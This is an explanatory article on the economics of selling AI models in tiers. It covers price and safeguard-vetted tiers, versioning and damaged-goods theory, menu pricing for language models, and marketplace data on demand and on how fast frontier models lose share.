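# Economic effects of selling AI models in tiers of capability

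## What does it mean to sell an AI model in tiers?

AI companies usually sell their models in several versions at different prices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer several models at once, some more capable than others, and vary how fast each model runs, how much use a subscription covers, which requests the model refuses, and whether customers need approval to use it. A tier is any one of these versions or levels of access. The practice is much older than AI. Airlines sell the same flight in several cabins, and software firms sell home and professional editions. Economists developed most of the vocabulary for tiers by studying cases like these.

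Some of what AI companies do fits that vocabulary less neatly. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which are the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with certain dangerous requests. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to everyone. Mythos has looser ones, and organizations must apply for it and show that they do security or biomedical work.

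Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Sellers bill AI use by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. Input tokens are what the customer sends, and output tokens are what the model writes back. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same rates for Fable. An approved laboratory therefore gets the less restricted model at no extra cost, and a company without approval cannot get it from Anthropic at any price.

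For most work the two models are interchangeable. On a test of scientific research tasks that Anthropic ran, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. They differ mainly on sensitive subjects. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, most Claude applications pass it to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A customer who pays for Fable and asks about malware may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8.

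Fable is a price tier, which anyone can buy. Mythos is a vetted tier, open only to customers whom the seller (or in some cases a government) has approved.

### Five ways to divide the product

Sellers divide AI models by ability, by speed or usage allowance, by safeguards, by date of access, and by the customer's country or type. The table has one example of each, at December 2026 list prices.

| Divided by | Example | Dollars per million tokens, input / output |
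|---|---|---|
| Ability | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 / 10 and 8 / 40 |
| Speed or allowance | Anthropic's Fable 5.2, standard and fast | 8 / 40 and 16 / 80 |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 8 / 40 for both |
| Date of access | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which went to selected security teams first | 4 / 20 (2 / 10 until November 30) |
| Country or type of customer | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, processed anywhere or in a chosen region | 4 / 20 and 4.40 / 22 |

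The most visible division is by ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and Sol as its model for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Astra costs four times as much as Sol. OpenAI's full price range is much wider. On the price list for its API (the channel through which software sends requests to a model), the small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth of Astra's current price. Google's current range is narrower, from Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 and $7.50, through Neon at $3 and $15, to Carbon and Argon at $4 and $20, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is one tier below Fable at half the price, and Anthropic recommends it over Fable for most everyday coding and office work.

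Some companies charge different prices for the same model depending on speed. Fable's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times faster for double the price. OpenAI offers more speed options for Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. Customers get 50% off the standard rate if they send work in bulk and wait for the results, 40% off if they can wait eight hours, and 30% off if they can wait two hours. Fast mode costs double the standard rate, and a mode named Ultrafast costs triple until the end of February 2027 and six times the standard rate after that. A million output tokens from the same model can therefore cost $20 or $120 this winter, depending on how long the buyer will wait.

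Subscriptions also limit how much customers can use. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for an allowance, and the better models use it up faster or have their own cap. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's guide from October, listed that earlier Astra model as part of ChatGPT's $100 and $200 Pro plans, with a limit on messages. On OpenAI's rate card for large organizations, faster modes also use up the included allowance sooner, at 2.5 times the normal rate for fast mode and eight times for Ultrafast.

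Some companies price their safeguard tiers differently from Anthropic. Google lists "Cyber Permissive" versions of Carbon and Argon at the same rates as the ordinary versions. OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, has two levels, each with its own approval. Daybreak Blue costs $4 and $20, the ordinary rate for its underlying model, while Daybreak Red costs more, at $12.50 and $75.

When a seller divides customers by date of access, the division does not last long. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model was still in limited release on November 9, and the next day Google published rates for its paid API (EconoTimes, *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20*, 2026). OpenAI had followed the same order in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra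 to Daybreak customers before subscribers (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Sellers that divide customers by country or type mostly do so with a surcharge on where the computing happens. Google adds 10% for processing requests in a particular region. Anthropic adds 10% for processing only in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing and for FedRAMP, the security regime for cloud services that US federal agencies use. Buyers choose these options, but usually because a regulator or a government contract requires them to. OpenAI also sells some models only to one profession. GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for the life sciences, costs $15 and $75 and is sold only to approved enterprise customers. A version of GPT-6 Astra for lawyers also requires approval but costs the same as the ordinary version.

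### What the buyer would pay and what the seller spends

Whether a tier makes economic sense depends on willingness to pay and marginal cost. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a product. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, which for an AI model is mostly the cost of computing power.

A job that gives a model a million tokens of contracts and gets back 200,000 tokens of analysis costs $16 on Fable and $8 on Opus 5.5 at list prices. Suppose one buyer would pay up to $25 for the Opus result and $30 for the better one from Fable. That buyer comes out $17 ahead with Opus and $14 ahead with Fable, so they choose Opus. A second buyer, who needs the analysis for a lawsuit, would pay up to $30 for the Opus result and $60 for the Fable one. That buyer comes out $22 ahead with Opus and $44 ahead with Fable, so they choose Fable. Each buyer does best by choosing the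 better tier if its extra value to them exceeds its extra price, which is $8 here. Because buyers make this choice themselves, the seller doesn't need to know how much each one values the better result.

The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but they often do not. Each model has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before answering, and that reasoning counts as output. Franzen compared costs on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether an AI's changes to a program are good enough for a real project to accept. Fable at its High setting cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 at its Max setting reached nearly the same score for $12.82, although its tokens cost half as much. Fable at Max cost $44.70 and did worse than it did one setting lower. List price per token is therefore a poor guide to which tier is cheaper for a given job, and buyers who rely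 on it alone will sometimes choose the wrong tier.

Marginal cost matters because a price difference that only reflects cost is not a pricing strategy. Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens for text that Fable has already processed and cached, and most of that discount presumably reflects computing the company does not have to repeat. Cost explains only part of the price difference between fast and slow service. A server that answers quickly handles fewer requests at once, so fast tokens cost more to produce, and bulk work can fill hours when machines would otherwise stand idle. Larger models also need more computing per token, but outsiders cannot tell from a price list how much of the price gap between Astra and Sol comes from this and how much from Astra's buyers being willing to pay more.

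### Three degrees of price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. In economics the term is neutral. Since Arthur Pigou wrote about it in 1920, economists have sorted price discrimination into three degrees by how much the seller knows about each buyer.

First-degree price discrimination means charging each buyer exactly what the product is worth to that buyer. No seller knows enough to do this perfectly, but negotiation comes close. OpenAI has a rate card for large organizations, but the company refers customers to their own agreements for the rates and discounts that apply to them. Two banks that use the same model may well pay different prices for it without knowing.

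In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same menu, and buyers' choices reveal who cares about quality, speed or volume. Economists call the quality part versioning. Examples of second-degree price discrimination include the tiers of ability from Luna to Astra, fast modes, bulk discounts, subscription allowances and Google's Flexible Savings Plans, which give a discount to customers who commit to a level of spending in advance.

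In third-degree price discrimination, the seller sets terms for each group of customers based on a trait it can check, such as age or profession. A cinema's student ticket is the usual example. The life-science and law models fit this definition because the seller checks the customer's profession, and early access to Carbon fits because Google chose who got in. The regional surcharge fits only in part. It depends on the customer's country and regulator, but some of it may reflect the seller's costs. Three companies with different data centers all set it at 10%, which looks more like a convention than a careful cost calculation.

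Mythos is harder to classify. Anthropic sorts buyers by group, as in third-degree price discrimination, but charges both groups the same price. Since the underlying model is the same, the cost of serving them should be nearly the same too. Strictly speaking, Anthropic discriminates in access rather than price, and any gain from the arrangement does not come from a higher price per token.

Other sellers have charged more for their vetted tiers. Daybreak Red costs more than three times as much as Daybreak Blue, but the two use different models, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in cost. Google's tiers are easier to compare because, going by the name, Carbon Cyber Permissive is the same model as ordinary Carbon with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Until November 30, Google gave customers half their spending on ordinary Carbon back in credits but excluded Carbon Cyber Permissive from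 the offer. For some weeks, then, security teams paid an effective rate twice that of other customers for what was probably the same computing. The gap closed when the promotion ended on December 1.

### What it means for a tier to last

A price tier lasts as long as buyers pay more for the better version than for the next one down and get something for the extra money, while a vetted tier lasts as long as approved customers can do things with the model that others cannot.

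The test applies to the tier rather than to any single model in it, because models are replaced within months. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 until Fable 5.2 replaced it at $8 and $40. Anthropic still has a top price tier, but it now costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, down from two and a half times as much. OpenAI's top tier also fell, from five times the price of Sol in September to four times in November. Erosion is the loss of a price gap or an access gap, and it can be partial, as in these two cases. It happens in three ways.

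Resale lets buyers get the better tier through someone else. Any seller who charges two prices has to stop the people who pay the low one from supplying the people who face the high one. Airlines do this by checking names against passports. An AI company has a harder time because a customer can set up a relay, a server that passes other people's requests to the model through accounts those people do not hold. Sellers and economists call resale through unauthorized channels a gray market. Where a price gap exists, the reseller profits from the difference. Mythos lists at the same price as Fable, so a reseller's profit would have to come from what unapproved buyers would pay for a model without the safeguards.

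A rival can imitate a tier without any leak by offering the same ability on easier terms, though this may attract only some of the tier's buyers. On a test of automated business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%, at half Fable's price per token. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable led by 49.1% to 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. A firm that automates invoices therefore has a cheaper substitute for Anthropic's top tier, but a firm that maintains a large codebase may not. Imitation goes furthest with open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The maker of such a model cannot easily charge some users more than others or keep any of them out.

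Concession happens when the seller itself gives the better tier away, moves its abilities into a cheaper one, or lets more customers qualify for it. Rojas reported that GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, so OpenAI sells much of its best coding ability at a quarter of the top price. Anthropic wrote in November that it had recently expanded the two programs through which organizations qualify for Mythos.

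One route can lead to another, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. When a company cuts its top price because a rival has caught up, imitation has led to a concession. A seller might also loosen its approval rules because a gray market has already made them pointless. Tiers can also end on schedule, as Google intended for Carbon's head start for security defenders, and that doesn't show that the tier was weak. The end of a launch window counts as erosion only when pressure from customers or competitors makes the seller end it earlier than planned.

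## Why would a seller offer a weaker version on purpose?

If a company sells one very good model at a single high price, people who would have paid a modest sum buy nothing. If the price is low, people who would have paid a lot pay little. Adding a weaker, cheaper version takes extra work, and some customers who would have paid for the better model will settle for the cheaper one. But it can bring in money from both groups, though only when the groups differ in a particular way.

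### An example with two groups of buyers

Suppose an AI company has 300 possible customers, each of whom wants one subscription. One hundred are large firms that would pay up to 100 a month for the company's strong model and up to 40 for its weak one. The other 200 are small firms that would pay up to 30 for the strong model and up to 25 for the weak one. The company knows these figures but cannot tell whether a given customer is large or small. Assume for now that serving a customer costs nothing.

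If the company sells only the strong model, its best price is either 100 or 30. At 100, only the large firms buy, and revenue is 10,000. At 30, everyone buys, and revenue is 9,000. So the company charges 100, and 200 small firms go without a model that would have cost nothing to give them.

Now the company adds the weak model at 25, and the small firms buy it. The company can no longer charge 100 for the strong model, because a large firm, which values it at 100, would gain nothing by buying it. The same firm values the weak model at 40, so it would gain 15 by buying that instead. To keep large firms from switching, the company can charge at most 85 for the strong model, so that they gain at least 15 from it too. At 86, every large firm would buy the weak model, and revenue would fall to 7,500. At 85, assuming that firms choose the strong model when they would gain equally from either, the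 company earns 8,500 from large firms and 5,000 from small ones, or 13,500 in all.

The second version costs the company 1,500 in discounts to large firms and brings in 5,000 from small ones. Each large firm keeps 15 only because it could pass for a small one, and economists call this gain an information rent.

Serving costs change the totals but not the prices. If each strong subscription costs 20 to serve and each weak one costs 5, selling only the strong model yields a profit of 8,000, and selling both versions yields 10,500.

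The company can earn even more by making the weak model worse. Say costs are again zero, and a small restriction lowers the weak model's value from 25 to 24 for small firms and from 40 to 34 for large ones. The company must cut the weak price to 24, which loses it 200. But a large firm would now gain only 10 by buying the weak model instead, so the company can raise the strong price from 85 to 90, which brings in another 500. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) shows this with a pair of demand curves, where the seller keeps degrading the cheap version until degrading it further would lose as much from low payers as it gains from high payers.

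The restrictions that work best matter to large customers but hardly affect small ones. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes the ideal case as a cheap version that is worth as much as the full product to small customers, and worth no more to large customers than to small ones. In this example, such a version would be worth 30 to every firm. The company could then charge 30 for it and 100 for the full version, and earn 16,000, the same as if it could tell large firms from small ones and charge each a different price.

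### When one version is better

Adding a weaker version can reduce revenue when it is too good a substitute for the customers the company most wants to charge. Suppose there are again 100 large firms and 200 small ones, with no serving costs, but large firms now value the strong model at 100 and the weak one at 80, while small firms value them at 50 and 40. Sold alone at 50, the strong model goes to everyone and earns 15,000. If the company also sells the weak model at 40, a large firm could gain 40 by buying it, so the company can charge at most 60 for the strong model. It then earns 6,000 from large firms and 8,000 from small ones, for a total of 14,000.

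The two examples differ in the percentage by which the upgrade raises the model's value to each group. In the first, moving from the weak model to the strong one raises the value by 150% for a large firm and 20% for a small one. In the second, it raises the value by 25% for both. *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (Anderson and Dana, 2009) generalizes this to the condition that price discrimination is profitable if and only if the percentage gain in surplus from an upgrade is larger for customers who are willing to pay more. Surplus is the product's value to the buyer minus the cost of supplying it.

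Subtracting the cost matters a good deal for AI. If the failing example has the same serving costs as before, 20 for the strong model and 5 for the weak one, then selling the strong model to everyone at 50 earns 9,000, selling the weak model to everyone at 40 earns 10,500, and selling both versions earns 11,000. The upgrade still adds 25% to what each group would pay, but after costs it raises the surplus from a large firm by about 7% and lowers the surplus from a small one by about 14%. A weaker model that is cheap to run can therefore be worth offering even when customers' tastes alone would not justify it.

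With only two groups of buyers, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. If large firms in the first example valued the weak model at 80 instead of 40, the upgrade would still add proportionally more value for them than for small firms (25% against 20%), but the strong model's price would have to fall to 45 and revenue to 9,500. Versioning breaks even when large firms value the weak model at 75. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* (Bhargava and Choudhary, 2008) gives a rule with the same cut-off for goods that cost the same to supply at any quality. Versioning pays if a business selling only the weak version would choose to serve more customers than a business selling only the strong version. Here a weak-only seller would charge 25 and serve all 300 firms as long as large firms value the weak model below 75. Above that, it would earn more by raising its price and serving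 only the large firms.

Sellers don't know what each customer would pay, so *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes experiments to test whether customers who would pay less also care less about the upgrade, as versioning requires. The most useful experiment lowers the price of both versions by the same amount. People who buy only because of the discount weren't willing to pay much before, so if they choose the basic version more often than existing customers do, the market fits this pattern. The researchers ran such tests on seat selection with an Asian airline, treating early and late booking as the two versions and offering discounts of 30% and 60%.

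The people who use a product most can also be the ones least willing to pay for it. Ghili and colleagues cite a study by Gardete and others that found this among news subscribers. This is a problem for any plan that charges more for a larger allowance. If heavy chatbot users are like heavy news readers, the $200 plan attracts people who find it hard to afford, while a well-paid lawyer who asks four questions a day stays on the cheap plan.

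### Mussa and Rosen's rule

The same arithmetic explains both examples. There are two small firms for every large one, so each sale to a small firm accounts for half of the discount that the company must give a large firm. In the first example, a small firm pays 25 for the weak model, and the company gives up 15 to each large firm, so the sale is worth 25 minus 7.50, or 17.50. Selling a small firm the strong model at 30 would mean giving up 70 to each large firm, so that sale is worth 30 minus 35, a loss of 5. In the failing example, a sale to a small firm is worth 20 with the weak model and 25 with the strong one, so the company should sell everyone the strong one.

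Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen solved the same problem in 1978 for a seller who can make any quality and faces buyers of every kind between two extremes. Let θ stand for what a buyer would pay for one unit of quality, so that a version of quality q is worth θq to that buyer. Each further unit of quality costs more to make than the one before. The seller knows how θ is spread across the population, but not the θ of any particular buyer. The most profitable quality for buyers at θ then satisfies

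C′(q) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

where C′(q) is the marginal cost of quality, F(θ) is the share of buyers below θ, and f(θ) measures how many buyers are at θ.

Suppose the seller improves the version meant for buyers at θ by one small unit. Those buyers will pay θ more for it, but buyers with higher values will also find it more attractive, so the seller must lower the prices they pay. These higher types make up a share 1 − F(θ) of all buyers, and dividing by f(θ) gives the lost revenue per buyer at θ. The right-hand side is therefore the buyer's value minus the rent that the seller leaves to higher types, which economists call the virtual value. The seller should improve each version until one more unit of quality costs as much as the virtual value, and should offer nothing to buyers whose virtual value is below zero.

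Suppose that θ runs evenly from 0 to 1 and that quality q costs q²/2 to make. The virtual value is then 2θ − 1, and the menu looks like this:

| Value per unit of quality (θ) | Quality if the seller could identify the buyer | Quality on the menu | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The buyer at the top gets the right quality. The lower half of the market gets no product, and the buyers in between get a worse one than they would pay the cost of making. The buyer at 0.6 would pay what it costs to make a product three times as good, but the seller withholds it to keep the buyer at 0.8 from switching to it.

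This result depends on each extra unit of quality costing more than the last. If every unit cost the same, the seller would offer only the best version, at one price. Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026) explain why in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing*. When value is proportional to quality, offering half the quality at slightly under half the price has the same effect as flipping a coin between a small discount and a small surcharge on the full product. A seller who has already found the best price can't earn more by randomizing around it.

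The argument fails when the product has several qualities, as AI models do. A trading desk might value a model's accuracy at 50 and its speed at 50, while a student values the accuracy at 30 and the speed at nothing. With 100 desks and 200 students, the best single price is 100, which earns 10,000. Selling a slow version at 30 and a fast one at 80 earns 14,000. Lahr and colleagues proved that with two or more attributes, the most profitable menu for a typical population has infinitely many versions, even if costs are linear. In practice, menus stay short because designing versions and choosing among them take effort. Lahr and colleagues expect menus to grow as software makes both easier. One price list has three waiting times and two fast modes for a single model, which suggests they may be right.

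### Damaged goods

In Mussa and Rosen's model, lower-quality versions cost less to make. Some sellers instead spend money to make a product worse. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named this practice in *Damaged Goods* and showed that it can leave every buyer better off. Their best-known example is IBM's LaserPrinter E. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), IBM released it in 1990 as a cheaper version of its laser printer, and *PC Magazine* found that the two machines were the same except for some added chips. The chips made the LaserPrinter E pause, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. Hahn (2002) noted in *Damaged Durable Goods* that the cheaper printer therefore cost IBM more to build than the original.

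Intel's 486SX processor, the other standard example, was a 486DX with the part that handles decimal arithmetic switched off. Its history is less clear than economists usually suggest. According to the IT History Society, all the early SX chips were DX chips whose arithmetic unit had failed testing, and Intel cut off the faulty unit with a laser and sold the chips cheaply. On that account, the early 486SX let Intel sell chips it would otherwise have thrown away. The 486SX counts as a damaged good only where Intel disabled a unit that worked.

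McAfee's paper has a clearer case. Sharp sold two DVD players in the United States. Both could play European discs, but the plastic cover of the cheaper one's remote control hid the button for it. Owners found they could get the full product by cutting a hole in the plastic.

McAfee also worked out exactly when adding a damaged version raises profit if both versions cost the same amount, c, to supply. Suppose a customer who values the full product at v values the damaged one at λ(v). The seller gains if the ratio (λ(v) − c) / (v − c) falls as v rises, for values of v around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. This is the same proportional condition as before. A version worth 80% of the original to everyone never raises profit, and neither does one that takes the same fixed amount off every customer's value. The damage has to reduce the product's value by a larger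 proportion for customers who would pay more. A Saturday-night stay requirement on a discount air fare does this, because it keeps business travellers from getting home for the weekend but matters little to most tourists.

Hahn found a second reason to damage goods that last for years. A seller of such goods tends to cut the price once the buyers willing to pay the most have bought, and buyers who expect this will wait. Selling a damaged version early to those who will pay less removes most of the later demand, so buyers are more likely to believe the high price will last. This matters little for AI sold by the token, because buyers use up their tokens and have to buy more.

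### A menu for language models

An AI company's customers differ in how many jobs they have for a model, how much each job is worth to them, and how they divide their use among drafting, coding and search. Pricing problems with this many differences usually have no neat solution, but *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2026) gives one for a case with a single seller.

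In one economic model, each customer has a range of tasks and places a value on doing each one well. Spending more tokens on a task improves the result, with diminishing returns. If returns diminish at the same rate for every task, a single index can summarize all of a customer's task values. For example, if results improve with the square root of the tokens spent, the index is the square root of the sum of the squared task values. A firm with two tasks worth 3 and 4 then has an index of 5, as does a firm with one task worth 5 or a firm with 25 tasks worth 1 each.

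If each of these firms has 100 units of computing, the first does best to use 36 on one task and 64 on the other, which gives it 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The second uses everything on its one task and gets 5 × 10 = 50. The third uses 4 on each task and gets 25 × 2 = 50. The firms also get equal value from any other amount of computing, so they will pay the same for it, and the seller doesn't need to know which is which. The general formula, from slides that Bergemann and colleagues presented in late 2025, has the same form. With a returns parameter σ between 0 and 1, the index is calculated by raising each task's value to the power 1/(1 − σ), integrating over the tasks, and raising the result to the power 1 − σ.

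After this step, the problem is the same as Mussa and Rosen's, with the index in place of θ. The seller should offer a menu of spending budgets. A customer pays a set price for a budget and spends it on input tokens, output tokens and other kinds of computing. Each is charged at its marginal cost, so all the profit comes from the price of the budget. Any other prices within the budget would distort how the customer uses it. If the seller put a large markup on output tokens alone, the customer would use less output, get less done with the same computing, and therefore pay less for the budget.

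The table continues the square-root example, with customers' indexes spread evenly from 0 to 8 and a unit of computing costing the seller 1.

| Customer's index | Computing it would buy at cost | Computing in its budget | Price of the budget | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 10.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 12.25 | 9 | 16.50 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 24.00 | 1.50 |

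Customers with an index below 4 get nothing. Much of the menu's effect comes from keeping the small budgets small, although it resembles an ordinary volume discount because larger budgets are cheaper per unit. The customer with an index of 5 would buy more than six times as much computing at cost.

The result rests on several assumptions, the most important being that returns diminish smoothly and at the same rate everywhere. Many jobs don't fit this assumption, and a single number can't describe the customers who have them. For example, a software patch may be worth nothing until it passes its tests, and a weak model may never produce a passing patch, however many tokens it uses.

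The result also requires that the size of a customer's index reveal nothing about its mix of tasks. If the customers with high indexes were mostly drug companies, the seller could earn more by pricing biology separately, much as OpenAI does with its life-science model. Virtual value must rise steadily with the index, which rules out some populations where customers cluster around certain index values. The cost per token must be the same at any hour and any volume, so the analysis leaves out busy periods and chip shortages. It also has only one seller, although Bergemann and colleagues separately consider a leading company whose open-weight rivals take the customers at the bottom.

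*The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), the first version of the theory, calculates how much a seller gains by controlling what customers do with their tokens. In an example with evenly spread customers, a seller who could dictate how many tokens went to each task earned roughly a tenth more than one who sold a general allowance. That gain is modest for the amount of supervision required, which may be part of why most AI plans let customers use their allowance on anything.

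Bergemann and colleagues see their menu in the plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell, and the plans do broadly match it. ChatGPT's monthly plans are budgets with a cap, and Google's savings plans are budgets agreed in advance. The prices inside the budgets fit less well. Nearly all the models in the three companies' current ranges, from OpenAI's smallest to Anthropic's largest, cost five times as much for output as for input. If these prices followed costs, the ratio should vary with the size and design of the model. OpenAI's charges for speed are also inconsistent. Ultrafast service uses up an organization's allowance at eight times the normal rate, but its full API price is only six times the normal price. If both rates apply to the same service, at least one of them is not set at marginal cost.

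### Which tiers save computing and which only restrict

Discounts for cached text come closest to reflecting only the seller's costs. Usage allowances also reflect costs, since a customer with a larger allowance uses more machines. But allowances restrict small customers, who get less than they would buy if the price equaled the seller's cost.

Capability tiers reflect a mix of real cost differences and deliberate weakening, in proportions that only the seller knows. A small model such as Luna is cheaper to run than Astra, so it is not a deliberately weakened product like the LaserPrinter E. The failing example above shows how a low serving cost can be reason enough to sell such a model.

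Speed is also a mixed case, and hard to judge. A discount for customers who can wait eight hours reflects a real saving if their work fills idle machines, but it would be a restriction if the machines finished the work in minutes and the seller held back the results. McAfee tested the delivery company FedEx for this in 2006 by posting next-day and second-day packages together from Pasadena to four places. Three of the four second-day packages spent a day in a Los Angeles depot and then travelled overnight like the next-day ones. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on bulk AI jobs, although it would be easy.

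Higher prices for customised models are a clear case of restriction. In January 2025 OpenAI charged more per token for a model that a customer had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the customer's own examples, than for the ordinary model. Bergemann and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not change a model's size, so it should not change the cost of running it. The customers who fine-tune are the ones with the most valuable uses, so OpenAI can charge them more without having to identify them.

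Withholding early access or looser safeguards saves no computing either. Fable is Mythos with stronger filters, much as IBM's slow printer was a faster printer deliberately slowed down. But IBM sold the slow printer at a discount, while Anthropic charges the same for Fable as for Mythos, so the filters cannot be meant to sort buyers by what they will pay.

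## How do buyers spread across tiers, and how long does the top price hold?

AI companies publish little about how their buyers differ, so most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to hundreds of models through one account. Customers there pay the developer's list price plus a small fee and can switch models by changing one line of text, so OpenRouter is a good place to see what people choose when switching is easy. Its data leave out banks with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT on their phones, because neither group buys through it.

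*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The data include each request's model, token count and cost, but not its text. The paper identifies four kinds of model, and the table gives an example of each. Prices are what customers paid per million tokens, input and output combined, after discounts for cached text.

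| Kind of model | Example | Price paid | Use compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, heavy use | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 1 |
| Expensive, heavy use | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 1.5 times |
| Cheap, little use | Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | about 1/6,000 |
| Very expensive, little use | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | about 1/1,800 |

Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Claude cost 13 times as much. Almost nobody used Qwen, which cost a third as much as Gemini. GPT-5 Pro had only just come out, so its usage figure is probably too low.

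The kind of work explains part of this spread. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) matched OpenRouter's records to an index of test scores. Programmers used models that averaged 0.51, and people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. The best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7, but nine-tenths of all tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Customers doing search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, against $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure is surprising, since lawyers ought to be willing to pay for accuracy, but it may only mean that law firms buy elsewhere.

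### Why a cheaper model doesn't show what a price cut would do

Aubakirova and colleagues compared each model's use with its price and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They concluded that demand responds weakly to price, and that companies with the best models can therefore charge a lot for them.

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. Here it would be between -0.05 and -0.07. If customers really behaved that way, doubling the price would reduce use by only 3 to 5% and nearly double revenue, so sellers would keep raising prices until customers started to leave.

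The line is flat because it compares different models, so it doesn't show how customers respond to price. Suppose a weak model costs $1 and handles 100 billion tokens a week, while a much better one costs $10 and handles 86 billion. The better model keeps its customers at $10 because of its quality, and if its price fell to $1, it might take nearly all of the weak model's work. Measuring the response to price requires changing the price of the same model. The prices in the study also depend partly on use. A customer who sends the same long document a hundred times gets the discount for cached text, so some kinds of heavy use lower a model's average price.

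Open-weight models help with this problem because many companies host the same one at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily records of such models. When they compared different models on the same day, allowing for speed and a few other features, the elasticity was -0.55. When they compared hosts of the same model, it was -1.08, and their most careful version gave -1.11. A host that charges 10% less gets roughly 11% more use. But this estimate measures how easily customers move between suppliers of an identical product, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those moves by sending requests to cheaper hosts. A seller of tiers needs to know how customers choose between models that differ in quality, such as Fable and Opus.

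Closed models offer almost no price changes to study. Their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, against 10.5% for open models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tried to estimate elasticity from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, but the rivals barely changed their own. The method also gave much the same elasticity in every other eight-week period they tried, so it was again picking up ordinary differences between models. The paper's estimate of about -0.7 has the same flaw as the flat line, though less severely, and nobody has yet published a convincing elasticity for a top tier.

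### One model or several

In simple examples of versioning, each buyer picks one version. Real customers could send hard jobs to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheaper model, which would earn the seller less from each customer. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used several models. Two of them, the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. Claude cost more than Gemini ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin took this as a sign that models differ in ways the tests miss, or that habit and good integration with the coding apps keep people from switching.

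An app has many users, though, and each may stick to one model. Demirer and colleagues checked this with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which track each firm's use separately. In mid-2025 about half of the firms used a single model in a given month, down from three-quarters two years earlier. Most of the firms that used more than one still sent over 90% of their work to one model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing work by difficulty. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the records may not show when a firm also used another company's model. If the pattern holds, a firm that decides the cheaper tier is good enough will move nearly all of its spending there.

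### The price stays and the buyers leave

Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for ability when it came out. Excluding the first four weeks, when customers are still adopting a new model, the typical frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20. After a year, it had about 4% of that share left, though its list price had usually not changed.

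How quickly frontier versions lose share depends on the work, because programmers want the newest model while translators are happy with one that already works. Frontier versions' share of programming use halved in nine weeks and their share of role-play halved in about seven months, but their share of translation did not shrink.

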